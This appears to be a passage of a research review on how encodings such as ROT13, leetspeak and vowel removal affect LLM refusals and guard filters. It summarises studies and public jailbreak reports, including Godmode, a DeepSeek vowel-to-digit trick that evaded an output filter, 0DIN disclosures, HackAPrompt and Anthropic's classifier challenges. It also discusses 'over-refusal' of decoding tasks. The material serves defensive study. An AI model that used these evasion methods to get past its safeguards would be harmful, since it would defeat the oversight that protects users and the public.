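Recognizing harm during reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier internal measurements of poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of these models correctly identified harmful prompts and showed a strong internal tendency to refuse for most of their reasoning, but that tendency dropped sharply just before they began their answers. The prompts weren't necessarily encoded, but a model that decodes ROT13 correctly could fail at the same point.

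### When models decline to decode

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked models to decode encoded text without acting on it. They used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful requests and 100 short openings of harmful answers, each encoded in nine ciphers. The nine included a shift of 3 but not ROT13. The table gives the share of texts that two of the models decoded exactly.

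| Model and cipher | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shift of 3 | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse | 95% | 61% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 90% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, shift of 3 | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, Morse | 86% | 86% | 89% |

Claude decoded nearly all the harmless texts in the shift cipher, so it wasn't refusing the cipher itself. Its lower score on harmful texts suggests that it often read them and declined because of their content.

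Maskey and colleagues treat a drop in the decoding score as a sign of refusal, but some drops look more like mistakes. They also scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much wording it shared with the correct text. With the shift cipher, Claude's overlap score fell from 1.00 on harmless texts to 0.65 on harmful requests, about as far as its exact score. Its failed replies therefore usually had little in common with the correct text, as one would expect of refusals. With Atbash, its overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which means that Claude decoded most of the harmful requests with small errors. GPT-4o's failures with the shift cipher were also mostly small errors.

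One such error was "boom" for "bomb". Maskey and colleagues think safety training may suppress exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones. The error could also be the same kind of guess that turned "guns" into "fonts". The two sets of texts also differed in length and style, which could account for part of the gap.

They call a refusal to decode a harmful request "over-refusal", because decoding a message isn't the same as doing what it asks. A moderator who needs to read a coded message would probably agree. These refusals differ from those of Llama 3.1 8B, which refused harmless encoded text in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

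### Filters before and after the model

Maskey and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o and repeated the test. The results for the shift of 3 show what each defence blocked.

| Defence | Harmless texts decoded | Harmful requests decoded | Harmful answers decoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% | 93% |
| Perplexity filter on the input | 10% | 6% | 4% |
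| Llama Guard on the output | 91% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o checking its own output | 94% | 10% | 5% |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when it screened the encoded input, but when it screened GPT-4o's decoded output, it stopped most of the harmful text and let the harmless text through. The classifier and the harmful content were the same in both tests, so the encoding caused the failure on the input. This supports the explanation that encoded requests get past the filter because it can't decode them.

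The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Text in a shift cipher has a very low probability, so the filter blocked both harmless and harmful messages. It had no effect on Morse code, where GPT-4o still decoded 90% of the harmless texts and 86% of the harmful requests. Morse may have passed because its few symbols repeat in predictable patterns.

The output filters had an advantage in this experiment because the task required GPT-4o to write the harmful text in plain English. They would lose this advantage if the user asked for an answer in cipher.

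### Undoing the respelling first

An operator can instead decode a message before filtering it. For ROT13 this is exact. If *x* is the original text, *e* the encoding, *d* the decoder and *f* the filter, then *d*(*e*(*x*)) = *x* for every text, and so

*f*(*d*(*e*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)

The filter classifies the decoded request as it would the plain one, so the cipher adds no errors beyond those the filter already makes on plain English.

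The decoder must first identify the text to decode. A cautious operator might run the filter on all 26 shifts of a message, including the shift of 0, which leaves it unchanged. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each version, it would flag 23% of harmless messages. Decoders therefore usually pick the version that looks like English and pass only that one to the filter. This works less well for a single word, which may become an English word under more than one shift.

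Decoding leetspeak is approximate. A table that changes 3 to E and 0 to O restores "h0rn", but it also changes "MP3" to "MPE" and a price of 300 to "EOO". The decoder needs rules about which digits to leave alone, and those rules sometimes leave a digit that stood for a letter. Such mistakes often don't matter, because a filter can still work with a few misspelled words.

Vowel removal has no decoder in this sense, because several texts lead to the same string. The best a filter can do is estimate how likely each reading is and add up the probabilities of the forbidden ones:

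chance that string *s* is harmful = sum of P(*x* | *s*) over every harmful text *x*

When a message has its vowels removed, a filter and a model can restore it differently. Suppose a forum bans questions about herons, and a user asks "Whch hrn s th lrgst?". If the filter checks only the likeliest reading, it may restore "hrn" as "horn" and pass the question to a model that then answers about herons. If it blocks a message whenever any reading breaks the rule, it will also block the same message from people asking about horns. ROT13 text has only one correct decoding, so a filter and a model that both decode it correctly get the same request.

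### A guard model with a decoder

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. The decoder checks for Base64, then uses a language detector to look for Zulu, which it translates into English. If it finds neither, it tries each alphabet shift until the detector recognizes English. They also fine-tuned the guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. The test applied ten kinds of jailbreak, three of which hid the wording, to the same harmful requests.

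| Form of the request | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Shift cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

These gains come from decoding and fine-tuning together. Yang and colleagues reported the separate effects of the two only as averages over all ten kinds of jailbreak. The original guard blocked 57.7% of prompts, the guard with the decoder 76.2%, the fine-tuned guard 92.3%, and the guard with both 94.1%.

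The decoder raised the overall block rate by 18.6 points, although only three of the ten kinds of jailbreak needed decoding. If the results for the other seven stayed the same, the block rate for these three rose by about 62 points on average, from 13% to 75%. Llama Guard blocked 82% of the same requests in plain English, so decoding reversed most of the disguises' effect without any change to the guard.

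The fine-tuned guard did well without a decoder. Its overall block rate of 92.3% means that it blocked at least 74% of the Base64, shift-cipher and Zulu prompts, even if it blocked every prompt of the other seven kinds. It had about 94 training examples of each, which seems very few for learning to read a cipher. It may simply have learned to flag anything that looked encoded, since every fine-tuning prompt was a jailbreak labelled "unsafe".

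Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned guard for false alarms on 2,000 harmless instructions, all in ordinary English. Without harmless messages in the same ciphers as the harmful ones, the experiment can't show whether the guard detected the harmful content or only the cipher.

Trying the shifts added a median of only 37 milliseconds to a check that took 333. The decoder would handle ROT13 without modification, since 13 is one of the shifts it tries.

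### Reversing leetspeak in Polish

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a normalizer, a program that restores altered spelling before the text reaches a classifier. Their classifier sorts Polish text into five categories of harm. The normalizer reverses leetspeak, look-alike letters, extra spaces and repeated characters, and leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

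On 520 harmful prompts, the classifier's F1 score was 0.496 with normal spelling and 0.415 with leetspeak. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The normalizer raised the leetspeak score to 0.471, recovering about 70% of the loss. Leetspeak had changed 7.1% of the classifier's decisions, and the normalizer cut this to 2.4%. Look-alike letters were easier to reverse, and the normalizer removed their effect completely.

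Górski and colleagues warn that this is a "partly closed loop", because they reversed alterations they had applied themselves. Someone writing leetspeak could use substitutions that aren't in the researchers' table. They had also trained the classifier on some leetspeak, so it was partly prepared. Since all 520 prompts were harmful, the experiment doesn't measure how often the normalizer corrupts a harmless message.

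They chose not to restore missing diacritics, the marks that distinguish letters such as *ł* and *l*. Removing diacritics loses information, as removing vowels does, but much less of it. For example, *łaska* ("grace") becomes *laska* ("cane"). The classifier still worked without this restoration, scoring 0.486 on text with no diacritics. This is mildly encouraging for defences against vowel removal, but a Polish word without its diacritics usually keeps most of its letters.

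### Training a guard on altered text

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports the most direct tests of coverage, using a small guard model for Russian and English. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and takes about five and a half hours to train on one processor, so its developers could try many versions. The training data contained eight kinds of altered text, including leetspeak, each in both harmless and harmful examples.

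One alteration imitates the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so *привет* ("hello") becomes "ghbdtn". Like ROT13, it replaces each letter with a fixed substitute.

An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, even though it had been trained on a very similar cipher. The developers found that the training cipher turned five of the Russian letters into punctuation, while the test cipher left them in Russian. After they matched the two ciphers and adjusted the mix of altered examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Other things also changed between the two versions of the guard, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing the mismatch.

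In a separate comparison on earlier versions, the developers removed the keyboard examples from training, and the miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. This is close to the experiment needed to test mismatched generalization, and it shows that missing coverage was part of the problem. It doesn't show whether the examples taught the guard to read the altered text, to recognize harm in it, or both.

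#### Misses and false alarms

The final version's errors varied with the alteration. Each row covers about 345 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones on related topics.

| Alteration (in Russian) | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All capitals | no | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
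| Letters replaced with symbols | yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewording | no | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The developers trained the guard on leetspeak but didn't include it in this test. The nearest equivalent tested, random symbols, roughly tripled the miss rate. Informal rewording produced the most misses, and it involves no encoding, so decoding alone won't catch every disguised request. This result fits the earlier evidence that familiar wording matters.

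The guard also flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. People do this by accident, so the guard would block ordinary questions from many of them.

Reducing one kind of error often increased the other. The version just before the final one missed 6.1% of harmful keyboard-layout requests and flagged 35.8% of harmless ones, while the final version missed 12.5% and flagged 26.2%. The sum of the two rates fell only from 41.9% to 38.7%, so the final version mostly traded false alarms for misses. A later round of training lowered false alarms on keyboard-layout text to 22.2%, but misses across altered text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the developers rejected it.

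A guard model that can't interpret a text well can still learn how readily to block it based on its appearance. Blocking more readily catches more harmful requests but also rejects more harmless ones. Better interpretation should reduce both errors. None of the changes that Oblakov and colleagues tried to the data or the training objective reduced both. They kept the model the same size, so they can't say whether it needed better examples or more capacity.

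Larger models gave mixed results. In their comparison of guards, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard made the following errors on altered Russian requests.

| Guard model | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 13% | 13% |

The larger Qwen models made fewer errors of both kinds, which is consistent with the argument for parity between safeguards and models. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed slightly fewer requests than a model 13 times its size, though it raised more false alarms. Its developers wrote this test and used it to choose between versions, which gives their model an advantage. They also considered training the guard on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, but despite its size, that model flagged 83% of harmless keyboard-layout texts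 as dangerous, compared with 25% for the small guard.

### Chinese characters that people can still read

Altered writing also affects recent general-purpose models when they act as moderators. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters Chinese text in ways that preserve its appearance, for instance by splitting 加 ("add") into its visible parts, 力 and 口. Two people who saw the altered characters out of context identified 99% of them correctly.

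Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the original and altered versions of the same texts. The alterations raised the rate of missed harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.7. When the models had judged an original correctly, they also judged its altered version correctly 75.7% of the time. Altering only the words that made a text harmful impaired the models' judgement more than altering only the words around them.

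Warning the models about disguised characters helped very little. On a smaller, balanced set, it raised the share of correct decisions they kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters, and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes from other scripts. Such a warning evidently doesn't teach a model to read disguised text. Wang and colleagues also caution moderators against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect and creative typography can look much like disguised text.

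### Familiar and unfamiliar encodings

A defence can cover encodings that its designers never tested, but how far it extends depends on how it works. DecipherGuard's decoder can undo ROT13 even if nobody tested it on that shift, because one procedure handles all 25 alphabet shifts, but it has no procedure for Atbash. Training examples gave less predictable coverage. The Russian guard was trained on several other kinds of altered text, but without examples of text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, it still missed most harmful requests written that way.

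A model that decodes text in its reasoning could cover far more encodings, because it can apply the same safety rules to anything it decodes. But Rivasseau's results with an invented cipher show that a model may read a new encoding without applying those rules. A filter's designers couldn't have listed that cipher in advance, so in such cases the main model's refusal matters more.

ROT13 should be the easiest of the three respellings to defend against, even though people find it the hardest to read. Vowel removal should be the hardest to defend against, but none of these filter studies tested it.

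## Reports from public systems and competitions

Someone who posts a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot has tested a whole product, usually a model combined with filters and hidden instructions, and the company can change any of these without notice. Researchers in a laboratory can hold the model fixed, send the same request in plain English as a comparison, and count the failed attempts, which people seldom post.

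### Leetspeak and "Godmode"

The best-known case involving leetspeak dates from May 2024, when a pseudonymous user called Pliny released a custom GPT named "Godmode". A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with standing instructions and shared, and Godmode's instructions contained a jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, the jailbreak seemed to work using leetspeak, and OpenAI took Godmode down within hours. After that, readers could judge it only from Pliny's screenshots.

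BGR tried it too late, but reports that journalists at the news site Futurism, like Pliny, saw it work. They reportedly obtained instructions for making drugs and stealing cars. OpenAI told Futurism that it had acted because of a policy violation, a statement that doesn't identify the safeguard that failed.

VentureBeat later interviewed Pliny and printed a prompt that had worked on GPT-4o until OpenAI patched it. The prompt asked for the *answer* in leetspeak and dictated the reply's structure, tone and length. Wei and colleagues found that dictating how a reply should begin can weaken refusal without any encoding, so the leetspeak may have contributed a lot or nothing. Testing the same prompt without the leetspeak would show how much it contributed.

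The security firm HiddenLayer published a jailbreak prompt that combined role play, imitation settings files and leetspeak. 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to pay people for reporting flaws in AI models, reports in *Quantifying the Unruly* that it removed the leetspeak because the results were stronger without it. It doesn't give scores for the original version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

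### What a screenshot leaves out

If a product filters its model's answers, the chance that a user sees a harmful answer is the chance that the model writes one times the chance that the filter misses it. The three hypothetical products below all show harmful answers to 40% of leetspeak requests. Each cell gives the figure for plain English, then for leetspeak.

| Product | Model writes a harmful answer | Filter misses it | User sees it |
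| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2%, 40% | no filter | 2%, 40% |
| B | 80%, 80% | 5%, 50% | 4%, 40% |
| C | 40%, 40% | no filter | 40%, 40% |

A screenshot of a successful leetspeak jailbreak doesn't show why it worked. The leetspeak may have weakened the model's refusal, evaded a separate filter, or made no difference because the plain request would have worked too. A tester can identify the third case by repeating the request in ordinary spelling, but telling the first two apart requires access to the model without its filter, which a chat service doesn't offer.

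A screenshot doesn't show how often a jailbreak works. If 1,000 people each try a prompt that succeeds 2% of the time, about 20 will have a successful result to post.

A public report of a jailbreak may be fake. In June 2024, a post on X went viral because it appeared to show a ChatGPT error message exposing a Russian troll account. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the message could not have come from the company's models.

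Testing products systematically is slow because automated jailbreak tools are hard to run through a web page. Palo Alto Networks researchers therefore worked by hand when they tested 17 public AI applications in late 2024. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to identify which defences were failing from the final replies alone. They divided defences into four checkpoints, according to whether a check applies to the input or the output and whether it looks for literal wording or intent, and aimed each of 13 techniques at one checkpoint. A successful attack suggests that the targeted check is weak, provided they matched the technique to the right checkpoint.

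### A filter that users could see working

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen Square, it began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed an apology. The model evidently did not refuse the question, and a filter removed its answer afterwards.

Two weeks later, Hombert (2025), in *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen*, got an account of the killings by asking DeepSeek to replace each vowel in its reply with a digit. This looks like product B, with the digits hiding the answer from the filter. His code used 8 for E and 2 for U, which don't look much like those letters, so DeepSeek was following a stated rule and didn't need to know leetspeak. But Hombert shows only one exchange, and the unusual instruction might have changed what the model wrote as well as what the filter caught.

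0DIN describes the same layering in models with political censorship. It found that safeguards were weakest in the model itself, stronger in the developer interface, and strongest in the app. Many tricks that work on the model fail in the app because the app filters the output. A trick's success on a downloaded model is therefore poor evidence that it will work in the app.

### Respelled text in the 0DIN disclosures

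0DIN publishes some of the reports it receives, with a score for each affected model. Three of these reports combine altered spelling with other techniques, so their scores do not measure the effect of the spelling alone. The leetspeak report, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Leetspeak Unicode" Tactic*, mixes leetspeak with Unicode changes. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Spelling Mistakes" Tactic* combines misspellings with a simulated dialogue. In *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Pronunciation Bypass" Tactic*, the user tells the model to read respelled text by its sound and demands a detailed answer.

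| Entry | Models listed | Scores out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leetspeak Unicode | 3 | IBM Watson 36, GPT-4o mini 73, Grok 2 82 |
| Spelling Mistakes | 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku 64, GPT-4o 64, Gemini 2.0 Flash 77, Grok 2 82 |
| Pronunciation Bypass | 11 | from 41 (GPT-4.1 mini) to 77 (GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) |

These scores measure how much of the expected content a reply contained, so a score of 73 doesn't mean that 73% of attempts worked. All of them come from one test, a request for instructions for making an illegal drug. The entries give no score for the plain request, so they can't show how much the respelling helped. This matters especially for Grok, because 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* lists Grok, Mistral and Command R as models that break content rules too willingly. A submission must affect at least one model besides these three to qualify for payment.

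0DIN also combines a tactic's results into a severity score from 0 to 10:

severity = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*)

*V*, *M* and *S* are the shares of vendors, models and subjects affected, and *F* is the average content score divided by 100. In 0DIN's example, a tactic affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average content score of 80. Its severity is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

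The formula has no term for reliability. 0DIN requires a tactic to be reproducible over several runs, but its earlier description of the formula averages only the successful attacks. A tactic that worked on one attempt in five could therefore score the same as one that always worked.

Comparing models by their highest score from several runs can also reverse the ranking given by their averages. When 0DIN tested HiddenLayer's jailbreak without the leetspeak, GPT-4.5 averaged 49 on the drug test but reached 73 once, enough to pass the bounty threshold of 70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 68 and never scored higher, so it was rated less vulnerable than GPT-4.5 despite its higher average.

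The published entries are also a selected sample. According to Figueroa (2025), in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*, 0DIN runs each submission against every model in scope and pays if any model scores at least 70. A leetspeak prompt that scored below 70 on every model would earn nothing, so its author would have little reason to submit it. Most accepted reports stay private. In October 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 795 hidden ones, which paying customers can see early.

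Figueroa's own comparison is closer to a laboratory test, because 0DIN runs the same collection of over 450 known jailbreaks against each model every week. In July 2025, 6 jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's o4-mini, 28 on GPT-4o and 82 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all three were among the five most resistant models. So the same jailbreak can fail on one model and work on another, but Figueroa doesn't report how many of the jailbreaks used an encoding.

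### HackAPrompt and the missing failures

The dataset from HackAPrompt, a competition held in 2023, includes the failed attempts that public reports leave out. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people, who attacked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and FLAN-T5, an open model from Google. Participants had to make a model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key when it had been instructed to do something else, such as translate a sentence. The target text was harmless, so the contest tested whether a user could override instructions more than whether a model would refuse a dangerous request.

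| Where the prompts came from | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice page | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Entries submitted for a score | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

Participants could try a prompt on the practice page before deciding whether to submit it. Someone who saw only the submitted entries would put the success rate at 83%, nearly eleven times the rate on the practice page. Posts on social media go through a similar selection, but nobody keeps a record of the attempts made before posting.

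Encodings were not among the most common techniques. Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts by type. Almost every prompt used simple or compound instructions, and the next most common types tried to make the model ignore its instructions or continue from a misleading context. The study counts typos as a form of obfuscation, but its chart is weak evidence for obfuscation's exact share because GPT-4's labels agreed with the researchers' own only about 75% of the time. If 2% of prompts used an encoding, mislabelled prompts could easily outnumber them.

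The rules may also have discouraged ciphers, because longer prompts lost points and encoded text usually takes more tokens. But some challenges blocked particular words, which gave participants a reason to respell them.

In one challenge, the organizers put a backslash before every character that a participant typed, which broke words into single letters and made the instructions very hard for the models to follow. Participants worked around this by writing in Chinese, where one character can carry the meaning of a whole word.

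At least 6,000 of the successful prompts worked only some of the time, and Schulhoff and colleagues warn that a prompt may stop working when a company updates its model.

### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic has twice invited outsiders to attack a version of Claude protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that check the input and output. In the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic offered rewards for a "universal" jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. They tried encodings among many other methods, but the strongest reports relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases and very long answers.

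Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the fault had let up to 128 further tokens through to the user. The participant would have seen a harmful answer with no sign that the classifier had flagged it.

Anthropic opened the second test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants later passed them all, one with a universal jailbreak.

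Anthropic lists "various ciphers and encodings" among the most successful strategies in this challenge, and says that participants used them to get past the output classifier, which is the same kind of failure as product B's. The other strategies on the list were role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection (slipping in text that the model treats as instructions). Anthropic doesn't name the ciphers, or say how often each strategy worked or which ones the four winners used, so we can't tell from the challenge how well ROT13 or leetspeak worked.

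Disguised answers also caused some problems for the automated grader, a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. About 1% of those fourth-question refusals would have passed if Anthropic had added steps to undo the disguise and used a grader without safety training. Overall, regrading would have changed 0.26% of results.

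The four successes don't measure how often jailbreaks would succeed in ordinary use. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

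### Reports from 2026

In 2026, Anthropic described two kinds of attack that had still worked on those classifiers. One scattered pieces of a harmful request for the model to reassemble. The other disguised the answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" or using riddles. These disguises change the words rather than their spelling, but like a coded answer, they can get past a filter that checks only the output.

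Anthropic replaced the separate filters with one that reads the request and answer together, which cut successful attacks by more than half. It then added a first check that uses the model's activations and takes less compute. In 198,000 attempts on the new system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Some of the attacks had damaged the model's answers, lowering its score on a difficult science test from 74% to as low as 32%.

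0DIN's published examples combine encodings with other methods. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes six tactics that had each affected several leading models. Three disguise text. One spreads a numerical encoding over several messages, another presents obscure notation as a debugging task, and the third has the model insert filler between the words of its answer. None of the three is plain leetspeak, vowel removal or ROT13.

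The jailbreak behind the US export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 involved no encoding. Willison (2026) quotes an account in which researchers gave the model code with known security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then manually turned the fixes into scripts for testing the patches.
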